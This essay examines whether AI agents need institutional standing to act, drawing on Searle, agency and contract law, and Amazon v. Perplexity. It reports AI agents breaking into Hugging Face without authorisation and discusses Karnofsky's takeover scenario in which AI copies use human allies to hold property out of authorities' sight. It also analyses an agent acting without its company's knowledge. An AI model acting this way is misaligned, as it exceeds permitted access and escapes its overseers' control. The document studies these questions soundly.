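# Institutional standing as a condition for effective action by AI systems

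## What institutions give to those who act

Institutional standing is a recognised position, such as that of a company, tenant, licence holder or office holder, that makes the holder's acts count for others. Companies have begun to deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software or other people as well as answer questions. This has made it a practical question whether an AI system needs its own standing to do consequential things or can rely on someone else's. The question also divides people who disagree about an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Some sceptics of such an explosion hold that no mind, however able, can generate standing for itself.

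The concepts needed to judge that claim are older than AI agents and come from philosophy, law and a branch of computer science that models organisations. The example of a lease is enough to introduce most of them.

### Ability, permission and power

Suppose a woman manages flats for a landlord and signs a two-year lease. She is physically able to sign because she has the document and a pen. She may also have permission, if the landlord has not forbidden her to let this flat for that long. She may also have institutional power, which is the ability to change rights and duties by an act that an institution treats as valid. Because the landlord appointed her, her signature gives the tenant a right to move in and obliges the landlord to allow it. A passer-by could sign the same page, but that would not create a tenancy.

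An actor's power to do something and its ability to do it can stop matching over time. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified case in which an owner leaves goods with a broker and gives the broker, by contract, the power to sell them. If the broker becomes insolvent, the power lapses, but the goods are still in the shop, and the broker can still take a buyer's money and hand over the goods. Conversely, after an ordinary sale the broker may keep a power to sell goods that are no longer there.

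Their model has two layers. The physical layer is a network of possible steps, and someone can take a step if they are among those capable of it and its material preconditions hold. The institutional layer is a list of current powers and duties, which each step updates. Marino and colleagues prove that the steps people can physically take do not depend on the rules in the institutional layer. The proof is short, because nothing in the definition of ability refers to those rules, but the practical consequence is easy to miss. Revoking someone's authority does not stop them from acting. For that, somebody has to take back the goods or cancel the login. (The model leaves open whether an act without power still has its intended legal effect.)

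Some acts require only ability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was running on internal security tests gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain private information. The break-in worked even though the agents had no permission and nobody accepted it as valid. A lease, by contrast, works only if other people accept it as valid.

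### Why a signature counts

The best-known account of the difference comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In *Social Ontology* (2006), he describes a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. Over the years it decays to a line of stones that anyone could step across, yet people still treat the line as a boundary. The stones now keep people out only because people accept that the stones have a certain status.

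Searle's formula for such cases is "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill in the United States, and a name at the foot of a document counts as granting a tenancy under a given country's property law. The formula can also be applied to its own results. Making certain noises counts as uttering a sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and the promise may count as undertaking a contract. At each level, people in most cases accept a set of rights and duties, which give others a reason to act whether or not they feel like it. Searle therefore also offers a more general version, in which we accept that a person S has the power to do A.

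Facts of this kind are not matters of opinion, and anyone who believes that the bill is worthless is mistaken. But the bill is money only as long as people in general treat it as money, whatever the physics and chemistry of the paper. A manager's authority to sign likewise consists in how other people are prepared to treat what she does, so it could not be found by examining her, her handwriting or her intelligence.

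On Searle's account, cleverness alone does not give an AI system a status, but lacking a human body does not prevent it from having one, since institutions can attach a status to almost anything, or to nothing physical at all. Searle's example is the corporation, which comes into existence when someone makes the right declaration under a state's incorporation law. It needs a mailing address and a list of officers, but no physical object is the corporation.

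Some parties can also accept an actor's standing while others do not. Searle borrows an example from the economist Hernando de Soto, in which people in countries such as Egypt hold land without title deeds. Their neighbours treat the land as theirs, but a bank will not lend against it without official proof. Searle calls such proofs "status indicators", a term that also covers passports and driving licences. It is therefore useful to ask who accepts an actor's standing, and for which purpose.

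The philosopher Seumas Miller, in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, objects that Searle's account weakens the ideas of right and duty because it makes even human rights depend on whether people collectively accept them. The objection has force for moral rights, but much less for leases, licences and companies, because hardly anyone thinks those exist apart from the institutions that define them.

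### Power without permission

Searle's formula does not settle whether a person who can make an act count is also allowed to perform it. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot addressed this problem in 1996 with a formal logic of institutional power. In its central relation, one act or state of affairs, A, counts as another, B, under an institution's rules. At an auction, for example, raising a hand counts as making a bid. A person has institutional power when their doing A counts as bringing about B. The logic treats permission separately, so neither power nor permission implies the other.

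Artikis and Sergot's *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* repeats an example that Jones and Sergot took from the logician David Makinson. Church authorities forbid a priest to marry a couple when only one of them belongs to the religion, unless both promise to raise their children in it. If the priest performs the ceremony without that promise, the couple are still married under the church's own rules, but he faces a reprimand. He has the power to marry them but not the permission. Jones and Sergot add that a priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony keeps his power and lacks only the ability.

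Artikis and Sergot turned these distinctions into working code for NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods. A buyer's program sends a message accepting a quoted price, which creates a contract only if the sender holds the role of consumer at that moment, the other side still holds the role of merchant, and the merchant validly issued a quote that has not expired. If the sender lacks the power to accept, the same message obliges nobody to deliver. A consumer loses this power if the merchant loses its role, even if nothing about the consumer has changed. In one version, the rules forbid a consumer to accept a price it cannot afford, but a consumer that accepts anyway is bound by the contract and may also incur a penalty.

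Lawyers made much the same distinction earlier. In 1917 the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld paired each duty with another person's claim, and each power with another person's liability, meaning exposure to a change in one's legal position. His scheme underlies eFLINT, a programming language for legal rules. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) names separating power from permission as an explicit aim of eFLINT's design.

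For AI systems, the distinction separates two kinds of legal barrier. A legislature could forbid AI agents to sign leases and punish whoever deployed one that did, though the leases might still be binding. Or it could make such signatures void. A ban works by deterrence, so it depends on someone noticing violations. Voiding the signatures removes the reason to want them, because they would have no legal effect.

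### Persons, contracts, principals and licences

A legal person is a human or an organisation that can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Most legal systems separate subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems are objects in every jurisdiction that has ruled on their status. When an object causes harm, courts normally look for a subject to hold responsible, such as its maker or owner.

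Companies and humans become legal persons in different ways. A state creates a company through its incorporation law and can also end it. Alexander and colleagues describe such legal persons as "constituted by law". Humans exist before they are registered, and the law recognises them. Under the United Nations' working definition, a civil registration authority confers legal identity on a human by registering the birth and ends it by issuing a death certificate. The definition includes no way to withdraw legal identity before death.

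A contract is an agreement that each party can enforce against the other. The parties create it through an offer and a valid acceptance, if both have the legal capacity to contract. One party usually cannot withdraw alone unless the terms or the law allow it, but both can agree to end the contract, and a court can set it aside.

Companies have to act through people, as the legal information service Singapore Law Watch points out, and individuals often find it convenient to do the same. The principal is the person or company on whose behalf someone or something acts, and who is responsible for those actions. Delegated authority is the right to act in the principal's name within limits the principal has set. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a standard summary of US law, an agency relationship begins when one person shows that she agrees to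 have another act on her behalf and under her control, and the other, called the agent, consents. An AI agent is not automatically an agent in this sense, because the definition refers to two persons.

The principal confers the authority and can narrow or revoke it at will, but outsiders may still be entitled to rely on the authority an agent appears to have. The teaching site LawShelf gives the example of a manager whose employer tells him to buy no more than $500 of goods from any supplier, but lets a vendor believe his authority is unlimited. If the manager buys $1,000 of goods from that vendor, he has broken his instructions, but the employer has to honour the purchase because the manager had what lawyers call apparent authority.

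The law is less settled when software is acting. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a right for the holder of an online account to let an automated system use it. The holder could revoke the permission at any time and would remain the contracting party, and the system could do only what the holder can already do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and that its access was technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted it legal authority. In the terms of the lease example, an agent with a password has the ability to act but may still lack the power.

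A licence is official permission to do work that is forbidden to others. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the US federal statute on agency procedure, uses the word broadly to cover permits, certificates, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission" from an agency (National Archives text). Under the same statute, licensing includes suspension and revocation as well as the original grant (Justia, *2021 US Code*, 2021), so the same office normally has the power to give a licence and to take it away. The effect of lacking a licence varies. Driving without one is illegal but still possible, while a document stamped by someone without a notary's commission is not notarised.

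### The intelligence explosion and its outside needs

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and its successors could do the same. Chan and colleagues describe the current version as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Part of this loop is already running. Anthropic reported that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability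 in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software-driven explosion as one in which the loop speeds up progress even with no growth in computing hardware or in the number of human researchers. Critics such as François Chollet, an AI researcher cited in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), expect fundamental limits or diminishing returns to prevent runaway progress.

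Access to institutions matters in this dispute because the steps of the loop require different things from outsiders. An AI system that rewrites training code inside a company uses machines that the company already has the right to run. Leasing land for a data centre or ordering chips requires a contract, and testing a drug on patients requires official approval. A legal person must hold the contract or approval. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. How much access to institutions limits AI progress therefore depends on which of these steps that progress relies on, and on whether the company that owns the AI system can supply the standing for them.

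## The argument that standing cannot be generated from within

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have several reasons to doubt that a very able AI system could do much by itself. One of them concerns standing. Different writers have supplied parts of the case since 2017, and together the parts make this argument:

1. What an actor can bring about depends on its surroundings as well as on its intelligence.
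2. For consequential actions, the surroundings it needs include institutional standing, such as contracts, licences, rights, trusted relationships and authorised roles.
3. Standing consists in how other people treat an actor, so no actor can produce it by thinking harder or by improving its own design.
4. Institutions do not give standing to AI systems, and AI systems cannot get the use of anyone else's.
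5. Therefore an AI system, however intelligent, cannot take consequential actions on its own.

Premises 1 to 3 apply to every actor, human or not, and only premise 4 is specific to AI systems. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on premise 4, which most of the sceptics have written little about.

### Intelligence and surroundings

Premise 1 became well known through an exchange in late 2017. François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His reply was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of very capable AI.

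Chollet argued that a mind is one part of a larger system that includes a body, tools, other people and a culture. People with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional control over their circumstances. He therefore expected that an AI system with a superhuman brain, dropped into a human body in the modern world, would achieve no more than a smart person does. He wrote that improving the brain alone is like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, which does not raise output because other parts of the system become bottlenecks.

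Yudkowsky's main objection was that this reasoning would rule out humans too. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and the smartest of them has never built a rocket, but that doesn't mean no human could reach the Moon. He thought differences between humans are a poor guide because human brains are all much the same size and design, and even Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's. He preferred the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without human games to learn from, and ended up far better than any human. He also pointed out that Chollet had established only that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, not that it needs so much that it learns slowly. Yudkowsky wrote that smart agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why economic growth did not end with a wheat shortage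 in 1200.

This is a good answer to the idea that surroundings fix how well a mind can think. It does less to show that a mind can manage without standing, because Yudkowsky's examples do not require anyone's acceptance. Humans never needed chimpanzees to honour agreements, and AlphaGo Zero could become the best Go player without permission, though it could not have entered a tournament unless the organisers let it in. Yudkowsky's most ambitious example is an AI system that can design proteins at will, builds its own biological machinery and so stops depending on the human economy. Such a system would have little use for standing by then, but a laboratory would have to make the first proteins for it, and the laboratory could refuse.

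Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues for premise 1 in a different way in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is more powerful because he inherits other people's discoveries and lives among banks, messaging systems and large organisations that coordinate millions of people. Grace adds that greater intelligence brings little advantage even within one society. By the rough estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

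Grace also disputes the claim that humans are too alike for such comparisons to be informative. In chess, the gap between the worst and the best human players is about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, while the gap between random moves and amateur play may be from 400 to 2,800 points. If human ability varies that widely and power still does not follow it closely, power must depend heavily on other things. The evidence is thin, though, because nobody has observed what happens when the gap in ability is many times larger.

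### Acts that need no one's acceptance

The most detailed support for premise 2 comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt the applications. Each happens at its own speed, and they expect transformative effects to take decades. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell remarks that buying more chips does not speed up the later stages.

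Their example of self-driving cars shows how an outside limit can slow even the technical work. AlphaZero played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving each new version could do.

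But some consequential acts do not involve adoption by anyone, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but is much more worried about misuse. They explain that they forecast slow economic change because organisations adopt technology slowly, while their separate argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They point out that an attacker can do damage without waiting for any organisation to adopt the technology.

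This concession narrows premise 2 considerably. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed network access and skill, and no contract or licence would have helped them. An attacker who doesn't need acceptance may still need other things from outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, and they want suppliers to screen orders more carefully. Premise 2 therefore holds for acts that must be valid, such as a sale, and partly for acts that depend on suppliers. It fails for acts that can be carried out entirely on computers the attacker can access.

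### Who can confer standing

Premise 3 follows from Searle's account of status, and none of the critics disputes it directly. Narayanan and Kapoor make the point more broadly in a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own technical design. For the same reason, they do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. The words "and should be" make the claim partly a recommendation, which institutions could ignore by granting AI systems more power than Narayanan and Kapoor think wise. The two also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve self-improvement.

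The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi question the idea of an AI system as an outsider seeking admission to institutions. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) had already described large models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see these models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense a complicated society into something people can act on, as prices summarize the circumstances of production and census categories summarize a population.

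Some people expect AI to take over the institutions themselves. Farrell and Shalizi discuss a paper by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, who suggest that a single general AI system might one day do all the tasks of a bureaucracy. They also cite Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who reportedly predicted "AI as governments". If this happened, premise 3 would remain true, because standing would still come from an institution. But it would matter much less, because the official who granted standing might be an AI system.

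Farrell and Shalizi reply that the idea of such a takeover rests on a misunderstanding of what officials do. In the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to weigh military goals against civilian needs without a common measure for trading one against the other. An optimising program needs such a measure before it can start. Officials at every level make similar choices, which Farrell and Shalizi regard as political. This is a convincing reason to think that automation will not eliminate these choices. But it does not show that a human has to make them, since a government could let an AI system choose and treat the result as binding.

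Their point about agency also has limited bearing on standing, because a system with no motives of its own can still place an order or send an acceptance on someone's instructions. Whether the order binds anyone depends on the authority behind it, as with the buyer's program in NetBill.

### Getting the use of someone else's standing

Premise 4 has attracted the most direct attacks, but Grace defends a cautious version of it. She writes that a person's power varies enormously depending on whether they are employed, listened to, paid, a citizen or the president, and that people may decide not to give AI systems such positions. If companies sell the work of AI systems, the earnings will probably go to the owners. Employers also have reason to prefer humans for sensitive jobs, because nobody understands AI systems well enough to be sure what they value or how they will behave.

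Grace acknowledges that all of this depends on what people choose to do. She imagines a world in which AI systems hold no property and have no vote, but speak so persuasively that there is "a constant risk of people willingly handing them power". In that world, Premise 4 would stay true only as long as a great many people kept refusing to do so.

Holden Karnofsky argues that refusal would not be enough. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he sets aside superintelligence and supposes that AI systems can do whatever a human could do remotely from a computer. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that they coordinate against humanity. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so by his estimate the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is equivalent to 5 to 10% of the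 world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware.

Karnofsky answers the objection that humans could simply unplug the servers by saying that the AI systems could find human allies to hold property for them. Because the property would officially belong to a human, the authorities would have difficulty noticing and responding. On this view, an AI system never needs standing of its own, because any cooperative adult already has the standing to own a building and sign for a delivery.

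Karnofsky is right that a human ally would get round the legal obstacle. But he does not establish how easily an AI system would find allies, how long they would stay loyal or how many such arrangements would escape notice, and he calls his scenarios speculative. Having a hundred million copies also helps less here than it does in research, because it increases the amount of work they can do but does not enable them to sign a lease if none of them can sign one individually.

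In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast AI progress, dispute the idea that institutions will at least slow AI down. They say Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, when the boldest adopters will set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Most of those doctors used the website without waiting for a hospital committee to approve it.

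Alexander and his co-authors also think three groups of adopters matter far more than the rest: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. The writers expect these companies to use superintelligence, once they have it, against the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. They concede that industry faces higher barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories.

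In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Many of the other uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. The 76% and 12% figures almost certainly measure different things, and both are about two years old, so they are not enough to establish how fast doctors adopted AI.

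A doctor who follows a chatbot's advice still holds the licence, signs the prescription and answers for mistakes, so the advice takes effect through the doctor's standing even though no institution decided to admit the AI system. This is a serious problem for premise 4, which assumes that institutions control the use of the standing they grant. They often leave that control to the individual doctor, manager or official. But the doctor can also ignore the advice, so an AI system that works this way can influence decisions but does not control them.

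### Three readings of the claim

The claim that standing cannot come from within can mean several things. The weakest version is that no actor can confer standing on itself. This is true, but it is equally true of humans, since surgeons do not license themselves and judges do not appoint themselves. Humans and AI systems do have different starting points, because the law recognises a human as a person from birth and treats an AI system as an object. But that difference does not show that an AI system will fail to get the standing it needs.

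The argument's conclusion depends on a much stronger claim, that AI systems cannot obtain standing at all, whether directly or through someone else. This claim is false as a general rule. The law generally prevents an AI system from holding a contract or a licence in its own name, but an owner who lets an AI agent order supplies for a company has given it the use of the company's standing. The claim may still be true of a particular action, if nobody who has the required standing will lend or sell it.

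Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to saying that AI systems can obtain what they need only slowly. Whether that is true depends on the action, and only evidence about real delays can settle it. How much a delay matters depends on the pace of the rest of the work. A six-month wait for a permit makes little difference to a project that takes ten years. If AI systems were compressing years of research into months, the same wait would take up much of the project's total time and would give other people time to react.

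### A procedure for judging an action

Examining one action at a time is more useful than asking whether AI systems in general can obtain standing. The following steps work whether or not an AI agent is acting with its owner's approval.

1. List everything the action requires from other people or institutions.
2. For each requirement, look for a way to meet it. An AI system might borrow the standing of its principal, hold the standing directly, buy the service from an outsider who has it, or do without.
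3. Estimate how long each open route takes.
4. Find out who can revoke it, and how soon they would notice a reason to.

Lack of standing stops an action if any requirement has no open route. It delays the action if every requirement has a route but at least one has only slow routes. If every requirement has a quick route, it only changes how the action happens. The delay is normally as long as the longest single wait, not the sum of the waits, because most preparations can happen at the same time.

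Suppose a company tells its AI agent to open a small laboratory that tests drinking water, and the regulator accepts results only from certified laboratories. The waiting times below are hypothetical.

| Requirement | Borrow | Hold directly | Buy | Do without | Shortest wait | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | The company signs the lease | No | Rent time in another firm's laboratory | No | Two weeks | The landlord, within the terms of the lease |
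| Payments | The company's bank account | No | Pay a firm to handle the bills | No | None | The company or the bank |
| Certification | The company applies | No | Send samples to a certified laboratory | Only for customers who do not need official results | Six months to certify, or one week to hire a certified laboratory | The regulator, or the hired laboratory |
| People on site | The company's own staff | No | Hire technicians through an agency | Only with a fully automated laboratory | Three weeks | The staff, by leaving |
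| Customers' trust | The company's reputation | Only after a record of good work | Work under a known firm's name | Only with customers who do not check | None, if the company is well known | The customers |

The agent can get almost nothing in the column for holding standing directly, but this hardly matters because the company can supply nearly everything. Certification would delay the opening by six months. The agent can start within three weeks if it sends the samples to a laboratory that is already certified, but then another firm does the officially recognized part of the work and can stop doing it.

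Now suppose that the same agent tries to open the laboratory without the company's knowledge. It can no longer properly borrow the company's standing, so it must rely on outsiders who do not ask, or do not care, whom they are dealing with. The agent is as intelligent as before, but its prospects are worse because it has lost its principal.

### Combining the requirements

A calculation shows why sceptics and their critics can look at the same obstacles and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose that an action has five requirements and that an AI system has an independent 60% chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the system instead has three independent routes to each requirement, each with a 60% chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or 6.4%. It then meets each requirement 93.6% of the time and all five about 72% of the time.

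In general, if there are *n* requirements, *k* routes to each and a chance *p* that any one route works, the chance of meeting every requirement is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*n*. Chollet's bottlenecks increase *n*, and Yudkowsky's ways around them increase *k*. The chance of success is also sensitive to *p*. If each of five requirements had one route with a 90% chance of working, the system would meet all five 59% of the time.

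The 72% figure is too high for most real cases because routes tend to fail together. A company can withdraw its signature, bank account and good name all at the same time. An outsider who becomes suspicious may warn others. Banks in one country apply similar rules, so if one bank turns a customer away, the next is more likely to do the same. The human allies Karnofsky describes might number in the thousands, but discovering a few of them could set off a search for the rest.

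The table compares several ways the routes might depend on one another. In every row, each route taken alone works 60% of the time.

| Routes | Chance of meeting all five requirements |
|---|---|
| One route to each requirement, all independent | 8% |
| Three routes to each, all independent | 72% |
| Three routes to each, with a shared weakness for each requirement | 23% |
| Three routes to each, all depending on one condition | 60% |

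The 23% figure comes from giving each requirement a 25% chance of a problem that closes all three of its routes, such as a change in a bank's rules. Otherwise, each route works 80% of the time. Overall, the system meets each requirement about 74% of the time instead of 94%, and this difference compounds over five requirements.

The 60% figure describes a case in which everything depends on one event, such as the owner's decision to keep the system running. The requirements also succeed together here, which is why the chance is much higher than 23%. But extra routes no longer help, and the chance would still be 60% with thirty routes to each requirement instead of three.

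A long list of possible routes is therefore of little use until someone has asked what could close most of them at once. In the laboratory example, the company could cancel the agent's authority in an afternoon. The agent would lose access to the bank account, the power to sign for the company and the use of its name, though the company would still owe the landlord rent.

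## Acting under a person's or a company's name

Most AI agents in use today have never needed standing of their own. A coding agent edits files on its owner's machines, and a shopping agent orders through its user's account and pays with the user's card. Any resulting contract binds the owner or the user. US lawmakers provided for this more than twenty-five years ago, when the typical ordering program was a stock-control system buying parts for a car factory.

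### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a company running a bakery in the United States gives an AI agent a company card and the login for its account with a flour wholesaler. It tells the agent to keep the bakery in stock and to spend no more than $2,000 on any order. One night, while everyone at both companies is asleep, the agent sees that flour is running low and orders 40 sacks at $30 each. The wholesaler's software accepts the order a second later.

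Two statutes make this an ordinary sale. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that a national conference of commissioners recommended to every US state. It calls a program like the bakery's an "electronic agent", an automated means that someone uses to start an action or answer a message without an individual's review. Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use, so nobody has to have intended the particular sale.

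The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (U.S. Code, 2011) similarly bars denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind. Its definition of a person includes companies, partnerships and government agencies, but not programs.

An act done under a person's or a company's name is easy to attribute. According to the comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a purchase order is the buyer's act whether she types it herself, her employee types it with her authority, or her computer issues it when stock runs low. The seller can use the login, or another security procedure, as evidence that the order came from the buyer.

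The contract is therefore between the bakery and the wholesaler. The bakery owes $1,200 and the wholesaler owes 40 sacks of flour. Neither the AI agent nor the firm that supplied it owes anything under this contract, although the bakery may have a claim against that firm under their own contract. The table shows how these rules, and ordinary contract law, apply to some ways the purchase could go wrong.

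| What goes wrong | Does the order bind the bakery? | Who probably bears the loss at first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the wrong kind of flour, within its limit | Yes | The bakery |
| The agent orders 400 sacks for $12,000, and the wholesaler knows nothing of the limit | Probably, unless the wholesaler had reason to know it was a mistake | The bakery |
| A thief uses the bakery's login | No, if the evidence shows that the order was not the bakery's act | The wholesaler or a payment company |
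| The wholesaler's software sends 400 sacks on an order for 40 | Only for 40 sacks | The wholesaler |

The model law gives people more protection from their own mistakes than it gives companies from their software's mistakes. A customer who types 40 loaves instead of 4 into a bakery's automated order page can cancel if the page gave her no chance to correct the error, but she must report it promptly and return the bread without having benefited from it. If the bakery's AI agent makes the same error when ordering from a seller, the bakery has no such right. It must rely on any error-checking procedure it agreed with the seller, or on the general law of mistake. A company that deploys an agent therefore carries much of the risk of the agent's errors, which gives it a reason to limit what the agent can do.

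### Why the law does not treat the program as an agent

The bakery's program does much of what a human buyer would do, but the American Law Institute's Restatement treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A legal agent also has duties, including a fiduciary duty, which Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes as an obligation to act in the principal's best interests within the relationship. Imposing such a duty on software would achieve little because, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out, an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court.

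Unlike the software, the company that supplies it is a legal person that can owe duties and pay damages. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a US federal court allowed a claim to proceed that the supplier of an AI tool for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent.

When a program exceeds its instructions, apparent authority can help a seller who relied on it, as it helped the vendor who dealt with LawShelf's manager. The law firm Baker McKenzie suggests looking at which permissions and credentials a company gave its AI agent, and how it presented the agent's authority to outsiders. The bakery gave its program a login and a card and did not tell the wholesaler about the $2,000 limit. A court could hold the bakery to the $12,000 order because the program had apparent authority, or more simply because the bakery's own tool placed the order.

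Neither result is certain, because few US decisions deal explicitly with AI agents and the E-SIGN Act leaves courts some freedom to decide when to attribute an act to someone. The drafters of the 1999 model law assumed that a program stays within its preset instructions, but noted that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret "electronic agent" to reflect those abilities.

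The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case. The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and because the case concerned careless misinformation, it does not establish that a chatbot can make contracts for an airline. It does illustrate the drawback of holding a chatbot responsible, since the passenger could have recovered nothing from it.

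A California statute has since ruled out a similar defence. Baker McKenzie explains that a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### The other side's consent

The agent needs the wholesaler's acceptance as well as the bakery's permission, and the wholesaler may not want to deal with software. In *Delegation Rights*, Yukun Zhang and Kemu Xu call the unsettled part of this problem the "delegation gap". An account holder may place an order by hand, but existing rules on accounts, data and access do not determine whether she may have a program place it for her.

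Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in dispute since 2025 over the Assistant, an optional AI agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, that can shop on Amazon from a user's account. In a letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had agreed to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms, then gone back on this. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Perplexity also declined to label the Assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against the Assistant.

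The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on August 4, 2026. Its reasoning depended on how the product works. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions back, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read that word as referring to a person. They considered the Assistant a tool, so "it was the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Perplexity had similarly argued that any intent to enter password-protected pages was the user's (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses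 CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026).

The August ruling sent the case back to the district court for further proceedings. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, as Yona (2026) reported for the legal site FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

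Perplexity won because the judges did not treat its agent, the Assistant, as an actor in its own right. Otherwise, they would have needed to ask whether Amazon had given the Assistant permission to use its site, and Amazon plainly had not. The victory is narrow, because the judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open the case of an agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers.

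They also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray show how much that can matter with the case of hiQ, a data company. It won an appeal against LinkedIn under the same anti-hacking statute in 2022, but a lower court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. A platform can therefore still enforce a refusal through its terms of service, though US anti-hacking law may not help it against an agent built like Perplexity's.

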